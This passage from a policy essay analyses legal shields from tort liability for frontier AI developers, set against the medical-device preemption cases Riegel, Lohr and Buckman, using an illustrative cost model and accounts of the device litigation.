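A simple calculation shows how such a shield can change which framework a developer chooses. Let *c* be the cost of following a framework, *p* the chance that the AI model causes a catastrophe anyway, and *L* the damages the developer would then owe. A developer that cares only about money will choose the framework with the lowest expected cost, *c + pL*. Suppose *L* is $20 billion and the developer has three frameworks to choose from. The numbers are invented, and the last three columns give the developer's expected cost under different rules.

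| Framework | Cost of following it | Chance of catastrophe | Full liability | Shield for following any framework | Developer can pay only $4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | $10 million | 1% | $210 million | $10 million | $50 million |
| Medium | $40 million | 0.4% | $120 million | $40 million | $56 million |
| Strict | $100 million | 0.2% | $140 million | $100 million | $108 million |

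Under full liability, the developer chooses the medium framework because moving up from the weak one costs $30 million and reduces expected damages by $120 million, while moving from medium to strict costs another $60 million and reduces them by only $40 million. If the damages match the harm, the medium framework is also best for society.

If following any framework shields the developer from liability, it pays only the cost of compliance and no damages. It therefore chooses the weak framework and saves $30 million. This raises the chance of a catastrophe from 0.4% to 1% and adds $120 million to the expected harm, which other people bear.

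Liability can also fail without a shield. A developer that can pay only $4 billion treats a $20 billion catastrophe as a $4 billion one, which makes the weak framework slightly cheaper than the medium one. In this example, the medium framework is worth its extra cost only if the developer has at least $5 billion at stake. A richer developer would also expect to pay only $4 billion for the same catastrophe if victims had a 20% chance of tracing the harm to the model and proving their case.

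Some developers could pay much more than $4 billion. Transformer reported in May that Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $900 billion. But SB 3444 set no minimum revenue for developers. It covered any company whose model used more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing, and such a company might have few other assets.

The model leaves out reasons to take care that do not depend on courts. If a catastrophe cut a developer's $900 billion valuation by 1%, its owners would lose $9 billion, enough to make the medium framework worthwhile even with a shield. So a shield would weaken care most among developers that could pay large damages but expected to lose little else. A developer with few assets might choose the weak framework either way, though the shield would still deprive its victims of whatever damages it could have paid.

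The economist Steven Shavell studied the general version of this problem in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), which compares liability and regulation as imperfect ways to make companies careful. Each company knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how that harm varies across companies. Liability makes use of what the companies know, but it is too weak when they cannot pay in full or may escape a suit. Regulation does not depend on their assets, but the regulator must set one standard for everyone, which is too strict for some and too lax for the most dangerous.

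The best policy is usually to combine regulation and liability. The regulator sets a minimum, and the threat of damages leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it. The working-paper version, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), gives an example in which companies could each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the regulator should require each company to spend $86.12 on care. If each has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued after an accident, the best minimum falls to $70, and most companies choose to spend more. If each has only $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the best minimum returns to $86.12 and liability adds nothing.

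That last case gives some support to a shield. Where liability is very weak, removing it only slightly reduces deterrence, as long as a regulator has set an adequate minimum. In the example with three frameworks, a legislature could solve the $4 billion developer's problem by requiring at least the medium framework. The developer would then compare $56 million with $108 million and choose medium, even if following the required framework also gave it a shield. SB 3444 would have removed liability without an adequate minimum, so the weak framework would have qualified for the shield too.

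A real regulator might not know which framework is the medium one. In a companion paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies can pay for the harm, whether they might escape suit, and administrative costs. For frontier AI, the first favors liability, because developers know their own models best. The second and third favor regulation, because a catastrophe could exceed developers' assets and be hard to trace, but none of the three supports giving up both.

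### Predictability and innovation

The economic case for a shield starts with the mistakes courts make. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) models a world in which some companies are safe and gain nothing from extra precautions, while others are unsafe and need them. Because courts sometimes confuse the two, a safe company may not operate for fear of damages it should not owe. Society then loses if the activity has benefits the company cannot capture as profit. AI developers could plausibly argue that their models have such benefits.

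Schwartzstein and Shleifer propose that a regulator examine companies in advance and that the law reduce damages for those the regulator finds safe. If the social benefits are high enough, the best rule is complete immunity. They suggest that this might be true of vaccines but not of airplanes.

This is a serious argument for some shields, but not for one based on a self-written protocol. In the model, the regulator makes errors but still tells safe companies from unsafe ones better than chance. Following a self-written protocol is much weaker evidence of safety, because an unsafe developer can write an undemanding protocol and follow it perfectly.

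SB 3444 might not have been very predictable either. Lawyers would have fought over what counted as "materially enabled" or "substantially similar", and over recklessness. The whole Act would also have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, even if those requirements did not shield developers from liability.

Dean Ball observes in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that innovative technologies have very often had limited exposure to tort claims, and his examples include the COVID vaccine and SpaceX's rocket launches. Both had safeguards that SB 3444 lacked. Vaccine makers needed FDA authorization, and a federal program compensates some of the people their products injure. A commercial launch company needs a federal license and must either carry insurance for injuries to third parties or show that it can pay for them.

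According to Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, has argued that it is premature to rely on existing tort law while norms for AI are still forming. But if those norms are too unsettled for a jury to apply, a legislature should not treat one developer's choices as conclusive either. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly calls safe harbors risky because nobody knows how large the dangers are or how well mitigations work. It also considers the case for liability particularly strong when the victims are third parties, who had no chance to bargain with the developer. Most victims of a catastrophe would be third parties.

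### Candor, and narrower ways to protect it

The candor argument applies more directly to safety frameworks. The threat of lawsuits could plausibly discourage openness about risks, as Ramakrishnan fears. For example, a safety team might want to promise four weeks of testing by outside biologists before every release. A company lawyer might object that if one rushed launch gets only three weeks, the promise will be the plaintiffs' best evidence, whereas a promise of "appropriate testing" would be harder to prove broken. The lawyer might also dislike tests that could reveal a danger the company cannot fix quickly, because the results would prove that the company knew about it. If following the framework protected the company from suits, the lawyer might object less, and the public might get more precise frameworks and more thorough tests.

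SB 3444 would have strengthened this lawyer's objection. Under ordinary negligence law, the missing week is one piece of evidence among many. Under the bill, the developer could have lost its entire immunity over that week, which would have made a vague promise even more attractive. The bill would also have done little to encourage testing. Test results that revealed a danger could still have helped to prove recklessness, which would have been harder to prove against a developer that had never looked for the danger.

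Kierans and colleagues expect good documentation to make frontier AI safer and cheaper to develop, but the lawyer worries that the records may someday look bad.

Legislators could ease that worry without ending anyone's claim by limiting what a jury may hear, as American law already does in places. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot use safety improvements made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent, partly because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. Congress has also barred the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in suits for damages, although the investigators' factual reports remain available.

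A similar rule for AI could stop plaintiffs from using a promise that went beyond reasonable care as evidence of negligence. New York's courts already take this approach to internal rules under *Gilson*. With such a rule, the safety team could promise four weeks of testing when three would have been reasonable, without giving plaintiffs evidence to use against the developer. A legislature could go further and keep the results of voluntary safety tests out of court, while letting plaintiffs prove in other ways what the model could do.

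The broader protection would hurt victims more. In the hospital case, it might keep the engineer's warning about the threshold from the jury, and that warning could be the best evidence that the developer knew of the danger. The narrower rule would leave the warning admissible, and the patients could still argue that a reasonable developer would have set a lower threshold.

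## Medical devices approved before sale: why federal review blocked lawsuits

SB 3444 would have given AI developers immunity without any outside review of their protocols. Medical device makers have a shield almost as strong, but only for devices that the FDA examined in detail before sale. The shield comes from a 1976 statute that Congress passed mainly to regulate the industry more strictly, and the Supreme Court did not settle its effect on lawsuits until 2008.

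### The Dalkon Shield and the 1976 law

Federal law had required FDA clearance of new drugs since 1938, but it left new medical devices largely to the states. Devices became more complex in the 1960s and 1970s, and some failed badly. The most notorious was the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg recounted its history in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008). About 2.2 million American women used it between 1970, when it went on sale, and 1974. A House committee counted 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages linked to it by the middle of 1975, and by early 1976 more than 500 lawsuits sought over $400 million in damages. Other devices had problems too, including pacemakers, whose makers had recalled 23,000 units since 1972.

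In 1970, California passed a law requiring approval of medical devices before sale, and other states adopted their own rules. Congress followed with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the FDA power over devices before they reached the market and limited what states could require.

Under 21 U.S.C. § 360k(a), states are barred from establishing or keeping any requirement on a device's safety or effectiveness that is "different from, or in addition to" a federal requirement applicable to that device. The FDA can exempt state requirements, but by 1995 it had granted only 22 exemptions, all for rules on the sale of hearing aids.

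The clause plainly stops a state agency from ordering a company to build a different catheter. It does not mention lawsuits, so it is much less clear whether it also stops a jury from awarding damages against the company for not doing so.

### The two routes to market

The Amendments sort devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes elastic bandages, and Class II includes powered wheelchairs. Class III is for devices that sustain life or could pose an unreasonable risk of injury, such as replacement heart valves. A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval.

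To get premarket approval, the maker submits an application that typically fills several volumes. It must include the proposed label and every study of the device's safety and effectiveness that the maker knows of or reasonably should know of. It must also describe the device's components, how the device works and how the maker will manufacture it. The FDA can ask for samples and more data. It generally sends the first device of a new kind to a panel of outside experts, according to the FDA's *PMA Review Process*.

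The agency then decides whether there is a "reasonable assurance" that the device is safe and effective when doctors use it as the label directs. It weighs likely benefits against likely risks, so an approved device can still be dangerous. Under a humanitarian procedure, the FDA once approved a pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

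After approval, the maker must build the device almost exactly as the application described. It needs the FDA's permission for any change to the design, manufacturing process or label that would affect safety or effectiveness. But it can make certain label and manufacturing changes that make the device safer while the FDA is still considering them. The maker must also report new studies, deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

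The lighter route, 510(k) clearance, began as an exception. Congress let devices already on the market in 1976 stay there until the FDA required approval for them. To keep the makers of those devices from having the market to themselves, Congress also let in new devices that were "substantially equivalent" to old ones. The new device's maker chooses which older device to compare it with, although the FDA can reject the choice, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*.

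The maker must notify the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling the device. It submits proposed labels and advertisements, a statement of how the device resembles and differs from similar products, supporting data, and a declaration that the submission is truthful. The FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use as the older one. If the technology differs, the maker must also provide data showing that the device is safe and effective, and the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. After clearance, the maker can sell the device for as long as it remains substantially equivalent. The maker must notify the FDA again if it significantly modifies the device.

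The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval and 20 hours on each one for clearance, according to 1987 congressional hearings that Justice John Paul Stevens cited in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996). Congress had expected the FDA to review the older Class III devices fairly quickly, but the agency could not keep up, and clearance became the usual route even for risky products. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and gave premarket approval to 32.

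### Why clearance did not protect Medtronic from Lora Lohr

In October 1982, Medtronic notified the FDA that it intended to sell a new pacemaker lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The next month, the FDA found the lead substantially equivalent to older ones. Lora Lohr received a pacemaker with this lead in 1987. The pacemaker failed in December 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause. She and her husband sued Medtronic in Florida, alleging among other things that the company had used defective materials and had not warned her or her doctors although it knew of earlier failures.

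Medtronic argued that the 1976 clause blocked the whole suit, but the Supreme Court disagreed. On the design claim, it adopted a lower court's description of clearance as "focused on equivalence, not safety". The FDA had established only that the lead was no more dangerous than some lead from before 1976, which might itself have been dangerous. It had not required Medtronic to use any particular design, and it had warned the company by letter that clearance did "not in any way denote official FDA approval of your device".

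The claims about manufacturing and labeling were harder, because the FDA had rules on both. But those rules applied to almost every device, and the Court held that they did not displace Florida's equally general duty to take care. The Court suggested that the result might have differed if the federal government had weighed the competing interests for a particular device or group of devices, reached a clear conclusion and imposed it on manufacturers as a specific mandate.

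The justices also disagreed about whether a tort duty could count as a "requirement" under the clause, and five thought it could. One of them, Justice Stephen Breyer, imagined a federal rule requiring a two-inch wire in a hearing-aid component. He reasoned that because a state agency could not require a one-inch wire instead, it would be odd to let a jury award damages against the maker for not using one. Breyer still voted for Lohr because no federal rule in her case was specific enough to block her claims.

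### Why approval protected Medtronic from the Riegels

In 1996, shortly after a heart attack, Charles Riegel had a procedure to open a blocked coronary artery. His doctor used Medtronic's Evergreen Balloon Catheter, which had received premarket approval in 1994. The label advised against using it in arteries as calcified as Riegel's, and warned against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres of pressure. The doctor inflated it five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst. Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife, Donna, sued Medtronic in 1999, alleging that the catheter's design, label and manufacture violated New York tort law.

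A jury might well have blamed the doctor, but the trial judge dismissed most of the claims because of the 1976 clause. The Supreme Court agreed in 2008 by eight votes to one.

Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion set out a two-step test. A court first asks whether the federal government has established requirements for the device. Premarket approval had imposed such requirements, because the FDA had reviewed this catheter for safety and required Medtronic to make it almost exactly as approved. The court then asks whether the plaintiff's claims rest on state requirements about safety or effectiveness that differ from the federal ones or add to them.

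The Riegels' claims were about safety, so the outcome depended on whether New York's tort duties were "requirements". Scalia held that they were, because a plaintiff wins a tort case by proving that the defendant violated a legal duty, and the threat of damages can govern a company's conduct much as a regulation does. The Court had already read the word this way in statutes on cigarettes and pesticides, and in *Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026) it extended the device rule to pesticide labels.

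Scalia thought tort law deserved even less protection from preemption than state regulation. He expected that a state agency would at least weigh the lives a device saves against the deaths it causes, as the FDA does. A jury "sees only the cost of a more dangerous design", he wrote, because the patients who benefited from it are not in court.

This is overstated, since the maker can tell the jury about the benefits, and in many states the plaintiff has to show that a safer design was feasible. Stevens, who agreed with the outcome, objected that juries apply legal rules and do not make them. Still, a jury decides with one badly injured person in front of it, and juries in different states can reach contradictory verdicts on the same design. Courts therefore have some reason to defer to an agency that has already weighed the benefits and risks for everyone, but much less reason to defer to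 a company that has weighed them for itself.

### Whether Congress meant to block these suits

Ginsburg, the only dissenter, argued that the majority had misread the purpose of the statute, which was to protect patients. Members of Congress knew about the Dalkon Shield suits, but nothing in the hearings, reports or debates suggested that they wanted to end such suits. They also created no federal compensation for the patients who would lose the right to sue. She thought Congress added the clause for a simpler reason, which was that California and other states were regulating devices themselves and Congress wanted the FDA to control those programs.

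She also compared devices with drugs. The FDA's review of new drugs was at least as rigorous as premarket approval, and patients had sued drug makers throughout the decades of that review. She argued that the earlier drug laws had no preemption clause because no state had set up its own approval system for drugs. Scalia answered that if Congress had wanted to treat devices and drugs alike, it would not have written a preemption clause that covered only devices.

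Ginsburg seems to have had the better historical argument. Even Stevens accepted her account of why Congress wrote the clause, but he thought that the text reached further than Congress had envisioned and that courts had to follow the text. If that is right, the device industry got legal protection that Congress never deliberately chose to give it.

A federal bill that barred state "requirements" for AI models might likewise end tort suits without mentioning them. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress add an explicit savings clause to future statutes if it wants tort suits to continue.

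Ginsburg thought the FDA's approval was still relevant. Under her approach, a device maker could have won by proving that a particular claim directly conflicted with the approval. In most states, it could also have offered the approval to the jury as evidence of care.

The FDA had changed its position. In a 1997 brief, it argued that federal law did not block tort claims over approved devices. Margaret Porter, then its chief counsel, argued that even the most thorough regulation could miss problems and that lawsuits gave patients a separate layer of protection. In 2004, the agency told a federal appeals court the opposite, describing premarket approval as "a ceiling as well as a floor". Scalia wrote that the statute was clear enough without the agency's opinion.

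### What created the shield

Medtronic drafted the specifications and proposed the labels in both cases. So an AI developer can draft its own safety framework without that by itself ruling out a compliance defense. The defense depends more on what happens to the document afterward than on who wrote it.

For the catheter, three things combined to produce the shield:

- **A statute.** Congress had displaced state requirements that went beyond the federal ones. Without that clause, the approval would probably have been one piece of evidence for the jury. Most courts then treated the approval of a drug that way, however rigorous the FDA's review had been.
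- **Review of the particular device.** The FDA had examined this catheter and judged it safe enough to sell. The same statute covered Lohr's pacemaker lead, but nobody had reviewed the lead for safety, and Medtronic lost.
- **A binding result.** Medtronic could not redesign the catheter or weaken its warnings without permission, so the FDA's judgment applied to the product that Riegel's doctor used.

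SB 3444 would have supplied the statute but no equivalent of premarket approval. With such approval in the hospital case, a regulator would have seen the test results, decided that the cyberattack threshold was low enough, and barred the developer from raising it without permission.

Even after approval, a device maker like Medtronic can sometimes strengthen a warning before the FDA agrees to the change. Scalia's opinion did not discuss this exception. It probably would not have helped the Riegels, because the preemption clause bars additional state requirements even when a company could easily meet them.

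Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, also argues that preemption rulings depend heavily on how stringent the regulator's review was, as well as on the words of the statute. Sharkey would have courts look more closely at what the agency considered. Courts would block a lawsuit that reopened the FDA's weighing of risks and benefits, but allow one that raised evidence of a risk the FDA had not yet considered.

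Ginsburg noted that *Riegel* did not decide what happens when signs of a defect appear only after approval. At oral argument, Justice Anthony Kennedy asked whether a maker whose own laboratory had found a better way to make a device would have to tell the FDA. Medtronic's lawyer, Theodore Olson, didn't think so, but suggested there might be "marketplace incentives".

New evidence and frequent changes matter even more for AI, because developers update their models often and users keep finding new uses for them. The FDA has already had to adapt to software that learns. The maker of an AI-enabled device can now ask the agency to authorize a plan for future modifications. Once the plan is authorized, the maker can carry it out without a new submission for each change. Sharkey thinks the move toward lighter review before sale should leave ample room for product liability claims.

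### Parallel claims and the bar on fraud claims

After *Riegel*, a state can still award damages when the maker of an approved device injures someone by violating a federal requirement. The clause blocks only state requirements that differ from federal ones or add to them, and in such a case the state duty parallels the federal one. Suppose the FDA approved a heart valve with a strut two millimeters thick, and the maker sold some valves with thinner struts. A patient whose thinner strut broke could sue for careless manufacturing, but a patient whose two-millimeter strut broke could not sue on the ground that it should have been three millimeters thick.

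How useful a parallel claim is to patients therefore depends on how strict the federal requirement is. It works reasonably well if an agency has insisted on a safe specification. If an AI statute used a developer's own framework as the requirement, a parallel claim would only hold the developer to what it had chosen to promise.

In *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court also barred patients from arguing that a device should never have reached the market because its maker deceived the FDA. The FDA had twice refused to clear AcroMed's bone screw device for spinal surgery. With help from Buckman, a consulting company, AcroMed then split the device into its parts, renamed them, and sought clearance for use in the long bones of the arms and legs, which the FDA granted in 1986. Surgeons still used the screws in spines, which was legal because doctors may use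 a device for purposes the FDA has not reviewed.

About 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many of the patients alleged that Buckman and AcroMed had lied to the FDA about the screws' intended use, and that the screws would not otherwise have reached the market. All nine justices agreed that these fraud claims could not proceed. The majority held that federal law impliedly preempted them, even though the express clause might not have. The FDA has its own powers to punish fraud, including civil penalties and prosecution, and it can choose a response that suits its other goals. The Court reasoned that if state juries could punish the same fraud, companies might send the agency far more information than it needs, or avoid seeking clearance for useful devices.

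Stevens and Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the outcome for a narrower reason. The FDA knew about the allegations and had left the screws on the market, so the patients could not prove that honest applications would have kept the screws from being sold. The two justices would have allowed a suit if the agency had found fraud and removed the product, but the majority's reasoning ruled out a suit even then.

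Together, the decisions leave a patient with an approved device a narrow path:

| What the patient alleges | Can the claim proceed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The approved design was too dangerous | No | The claim would require a design different from the approved one |
| The approved label needed another warning | No | The claim would add to the approved label |
| The maker departed from the approved specification, and this caused the injury | Yes | The state duty is identical to the federal one |
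| The maker deceived the FDA to get approval | No | Policing fraud on the FDA is a federal matter |

The patient must allege a violation of a federal requirement, because the express preemption clause bars all other claims. The claim must also rest on a traditional state-law duty, such as the duty to manufacture carefully, or *Buckman* bars it. Lohr's claims met the second condition because she accused Medtronic of carelessness in making and selling the lead.

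Few patients' claims survived in the first years after *Riegel*. A law review study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that courts had blocked the claims in 77.3% of 75 lower-court rulings on approved devices. Most surviving claims concerned manufacturing defects, and courts disagreed about which manufacturing-defect claims counted as parallel.

Two other Supreme Court decisions, from 2007 and 2009, made these suits harder still by requiring plaintiffs to include more specific facts in their complaints. To show that a device departed from its approved specification, a patient may need the maker's internal records, which usually become available only in discovery, after the complaint is filed. Patients with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart leads were among those who faced this problem.

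### The attempt to reverse *Riegel*

Congress could have undone *Riegel* by rewriting the clause, and in March 2009 Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Frank Pallone introduced bills to do that. The U.S. Senate's *Medical Device Safety Act of 2009* (2009) would have added a sentence to § 360k providing that nothing in the section affected anyone's liability, or any suit for damages, under state law. The change would have applied as if Congress had made it in 1976, including to pending suits.

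AARP, state attorneys general and consumer groups supported the Riegels' case or wanted to overturn the ruling. Public Citizen's *Why Congress Should Pass the Medical Device Safety Act of 2009* argued that the bill would restore patients' ability to hold makers accountable for defective devices. The American Tort Reform Association opposed the bill and called it a stimulus for injury lawyers. The Heritage Foundation's *Killing Americans by Stifling Medical Innovation* warned that the bill threatened the large investments and limits on liability risk that new devices depended on.

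A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill in May 2009, and a Senate committee held one in August. Neither chamber passed it. Supporters put the same language into a broader FDA bill in 2010, which never got out of committee either.

Congress could also have kept the shield and compensated patients some other way, as it had done for vaccines. People injured by certain vaccines must file a claim with a federal program before they can sue the manufacturer, and the program pays limited compensation without requiring proof of fault. Congress did not set up a similar program for devices after *Riegel*, so patients injured by an approved device had to rely mainly on parallel claims.

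## Heart leads and birth-control implants: what injured patients could still claim

After *Riegel*, most patients injured by an approved device could sue only if the maker had violated a federal requirement. People with Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis heart lead were among the first to test which claims they could still bring. Women with Bayer's Essure implant went to court a few years later, when lawyers knew how to draft complaints to get around *Riegel*, and more of their claims survived. Both companies won important rulings and then paid large settlements.

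### How the Sprint Fidelis lead reached patients

An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart and shocks it when its rhythm becomes dangerous. A wire called a lead connects the device to the heart. In December 1993, the FDA gave premarket approval to Medtronic's Transvene lead system. Medtronic then introduced smaller leads through supplements, which are applications to change an approved device. The FDA approved the supplement for one of these leads, the Sprint Fidelis, in June 2004. That approval had the same legal force as a new premarket approval because the FDA judges supplements by the same standard. Researchers have since used recall data to study how well supplement review works in practice.

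Patients with the new lead began to get unnecessary shocks. Robert Hauser of the Minneapolis Heart Institute and several colleagues reported that the lead was more likely to fracture than others, and took their concerns to Medtronic and the FDA. According to the patients' complaint, Medtronic responded by writing to doctors that poor surgical technique might be to blame. In May 2007, it asked the FDA to approve a modified version, allegedly without mentioning the high failure rate. The FDA approved it in July, but Medtronic kept selling the old version until early October.

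Medtronic recalled the lead on October 15, 2007. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the leads worldwide, according to Twin Cities Business' *Medtronic Pays $268M to Settle Faulty Device Suits*. Medtronic recommended that most patients keep theirs, because scar tissue makes a lead risky to remove. Star Tribune's *Medtronic settles suits for $268M* (2010) reported 13 known deaths linked to the lead as of October 2010, four of which the company attributed to removal surgery.

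### Why the courts dismissed the Sprint Fidelis suits

The federal suits went to Judge Richard Kyle in Minnesota. In MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009), a Medtronic spokesman said there were about 1,200. The patients' lawyers combined them in one master complaint with about twenty legal theories, and Kyle dismissed the entire complaint in January 2009.

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, affirmed in October 2010. Judge Loken (2010) wrote the majority opinion in *In re Medtronic, Inc., Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation*. The design claims failed because they attacked the FDA's own weighing of risks and benefits. The patients argued that federal rules had allowed Medtronic to add a warning without waiting for permission, but Loken replied that a state duty to add it would still go beyond federal law. The patients also said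 that Medtronic should have stopped selling the old lead once it had approval for a better one, but the FDA had not ordered it to stop.

The patients also argued that Medtronic lost its defense when it recalled the lead, but both courts disagreed. A maker can therefore pull a device from the market as unsafe and still rely on the earlier approval when patients sue.

### The documents that patients could not see

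The patients' best hope was a parallel claim that Medtronic had not built the leads the way the FDA approved. They alleged that Medtronic had used an unreliable spot-welding method and had broken the FDA's general rules on good manufacturing practice.

Kyle held that this was too vague. The general rules apply to every device maker, and the patients had not named a specific requirement in this lead's approval that Medtronic had violated. Under *Twombly*, the Supreme Court's 2007 decision on pleading, that ended the claim before discovery.

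But the specific requirements were in Medtronic's applications to the FDA, and federal regulations generally keep manufacturing methods in those files confidential. The patients had requested the applications from the FDA under the Freedom of Information Act and received copies with so much blacked out that they could not find the specifications. They asked the court to order the release of unredacted copies. A magistrate judge refused, and Kyle dismissed the whole case a day later.

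At the appeal hearing, the patients' lawyers gave an example in which the FDA's approval requires welds at 400 degrees but the company welds at 300. A patient whose lead breaks would have a valid claim, but she couldn't know that without the approval file, which she couldn't get until a judge accepted her complaint.

Loken conceded that this argument would have "considerable force" in a suit over one defective device. He rejected it here because the patients claimed that every Sprint Fidelis lead was defective, had admitted that the FDA had probably authorized spot welding, and had told the trial court that they did not need discovery to answer the motion to dismiss. Judge Michael Melloy dissented on this claim because he read the record on discovery differently and thought the patients should have received the approval files, which were easy to identify and would have cost almost nothing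 to produce. He wrote that if patients must identify the violated specification before discovery, it is hard to see how any could get past a motion to dismiss.

Melloy had the better argument, because Loken's reasons were specific to the case, while the confidentiality problem affects nearly everyone who suspects a manufacturing defect. Other courts have been more lenient. A federal judge in Indiana allowed almost identical allegations to proceed in *Hofts v. Howmedica* (2009). In *Dunn v. Genzyme* (2021), the highest court in Massachusetts held that patients with parallel claims need not plead more detail than other plaintiffs, though it still found that Dunn's complaint lacked enough detail.

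An AI law that let victims sue only when a developer had broken its own safety framework could cause the same problem. The developer would hold the test records and might have redacted the commitment that the victims needed to cite.

### Why Medtronic paid when it was winning

Medtronic agreed to pay $268 million, including the patients' legal fees, to settle with about 8,100 plaintiffs. The timing partly explains why it settled after winning in the trial court. The parties signed on October 8, 2010, according to an order in *In re Medtronic, Inc. Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (D. Minn.), and Medtronic announced the deal on October 14. The Eighth Circuit ruled in its favor on October 15, so Medtronic settled before it knew whether it would win the appeal. A second appeal was then pending in the Minnesota state courts.

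Congress could also have revived all of these claims by passing the bill to reverse *Riegel*. Faegre Drinker's *Medtech Product Liability in 2010* (2011), a review by a law firm that defends device makers, recalled that at the end of 2009 Congress had seemed "poised" to undo the decision. That had become much less likely by October 2010, but the bill was still pending.

A small chance of losing thousands of cases is expensive. Suppose that without the shield each claim would have cost Medtronic $300,000, an invented figure, for a total of $2.4 billion. An 11% chance of having to pay that has an expected cost of about $268 million, before counting years of lawyers' bills. Medtronic could also easily afford that amount, with $15.8 billion in revenue in its last fiscal year. The company said only that it was pleased with the terms.

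The settlement came to about $33,000 per plaintiff before fees. In 2007, a few months before *Riegel*, Medtronic paid $114 million to settle about 2,700 suits over its Marquis defibrillators, or roughly $42,000 per suit. The comparison is loose, since the injuries differed and one suit can have several plaintiffs. Still, it suggests that the shield lowered settlements without making the claims worthless.

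### Failure to report injuries to the FDA

The Sprint Fidelis patients also claimed that Medtronic breached its duty to report injuries and malfunctions to the FDA. The company had filed 120 reports on the lead in September 2007, which the patients said was too late. A claim based on late or missing reports avoids the express preemption clause, because federal law already requires the reports. But the Eighth Circuit held that *Buckman* barred the patients' claim. To get past *Buckman*, a patient has to persuade a court that the failure to report also breached a duty that state law imposed for the patient's benefit.

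Richard Stengel managed this, at least in federal court. In October 2000, surgeons in Arizona implanted a Medtronic pump in his abdomen to deliver pain medication to his spine. He collapsed in February 2005 and was left permanently paraplegic. His complaint alleged that Medtronic knew of serious risks by then but had not reported them. FDA inspectors discovered this at a Medtronic facility about two years after his injury, and the company recalled the device in March 2008.

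Eleven judges of the Ninth Circuit unanimously let the claim go forward. Arizona requires manufacturers to warn of dangers they discover after sale. In *Stengel v. Medtronic, Inc*, Fletcher (2013) reasoned that a company could meet this duty by warning a third party that was reasonably sure to pass the information on, and that the FDA could be that third party.

Judge Paul Watford wrote separately to explain why the Stengels' claim relied on Medtronic's duty to report to the FDA. A claim that Medtronic should have told doctors directly was preempted because federal law did not require it to do so. But under the FDA-reporting theory, the Stengels would eventually have to prove that a proper report would have reached Richard's doctors in time. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2014, according to Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Reinforces Need for Robust Adverse Event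 Reporting Process*.

Raymond Conklin brought nearly the same claim over a later model of the pump, but in Arizona state court. He alleged that the pump permanently injured him in 2013 by giving him too much medication, and that the FDA had already sent Medtronic warning letters about missing reports. In December 2018, the Arizona Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. Justice Pelander (2018), in *Conklin v. Medtronic*, wrote that the Ninth Circuit had misunderstood Arizona law. A device maker can satisfy its duty to warn by warning the professionals who treat the patient, but the FDA is not one of them. The FDA may publish the reports it receives but does not have to, and doctors must search a database to find the ones it publishes. Since Arizona law did not require reports to the FDA, Conklin was trying to enforce federal law, which *Buckman* forbids.

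| | *Stengel* (Ninth Circuit, 2013) | *Conklin* (Arizona Supreme Court, 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Does Arizona's duty to warn cover reports to the FDA? | Yes, the FDA could pass the warning on | No, the FDA is not a health care provider |
| Is the claim expressly preempted? | No | Not decided |
| Is it impliedly preempted under *Buckman*? | No | Yes |
| Result | The suit could continue | The suit ended |

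A state's highest court has final authority over that state's law, so *Conklin* undid *Stengel* in Arizona. FDLI's *Conklin v. Medtronic, Inc* (2019), a commentary on the two cases, points out that the Ninth Circuit had cited no Arizona authority for a duty to warn the FDA. Watford's stronger argument was that missing reports also mislead the doctors who use the device. That is convincing if doctors rely on the FDA's data, but a patient would have to prove that they do.

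Elsewhere, the answer still depends on the state. A California appeals court followed *Stengel* in 2014, and Connecticut's highest court accepted a similar theory in *Glover v. Bausch & Lomb* (2022). The federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama rejected it in 2017, as did an appeals court in Illinois.

Even if a court accepts the theory, the patient may not reach a jury. Yeary (2022), writing on a defense lawyers' blog, described a California case in which Medtronic had to show at summary judgment, after discovery, that it had not failed to report injuries to the FDA, and did so with testimony.

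### What survived of the Essure suits

Essure consisted of metal coils that a doctor placed in a woman's fallopian tubes to block them permanently. The FDA approved it in November 2002, with conditions on labeling and advertising. Bayer bought Essure's developer, Conceptus, for $1.1 billion in 2013. Women alleged that the coils moved, broke, corroded or pierced their organs.

In the leading federal suits, in Philadelphia, the plaintiffs' lawyers focused on things Bayer had allegedly done outside the terms of the approval, such as training doctors badly, mishandling complaints and making misleading promises in advertisements. None of the seven claims challenged the approved design.

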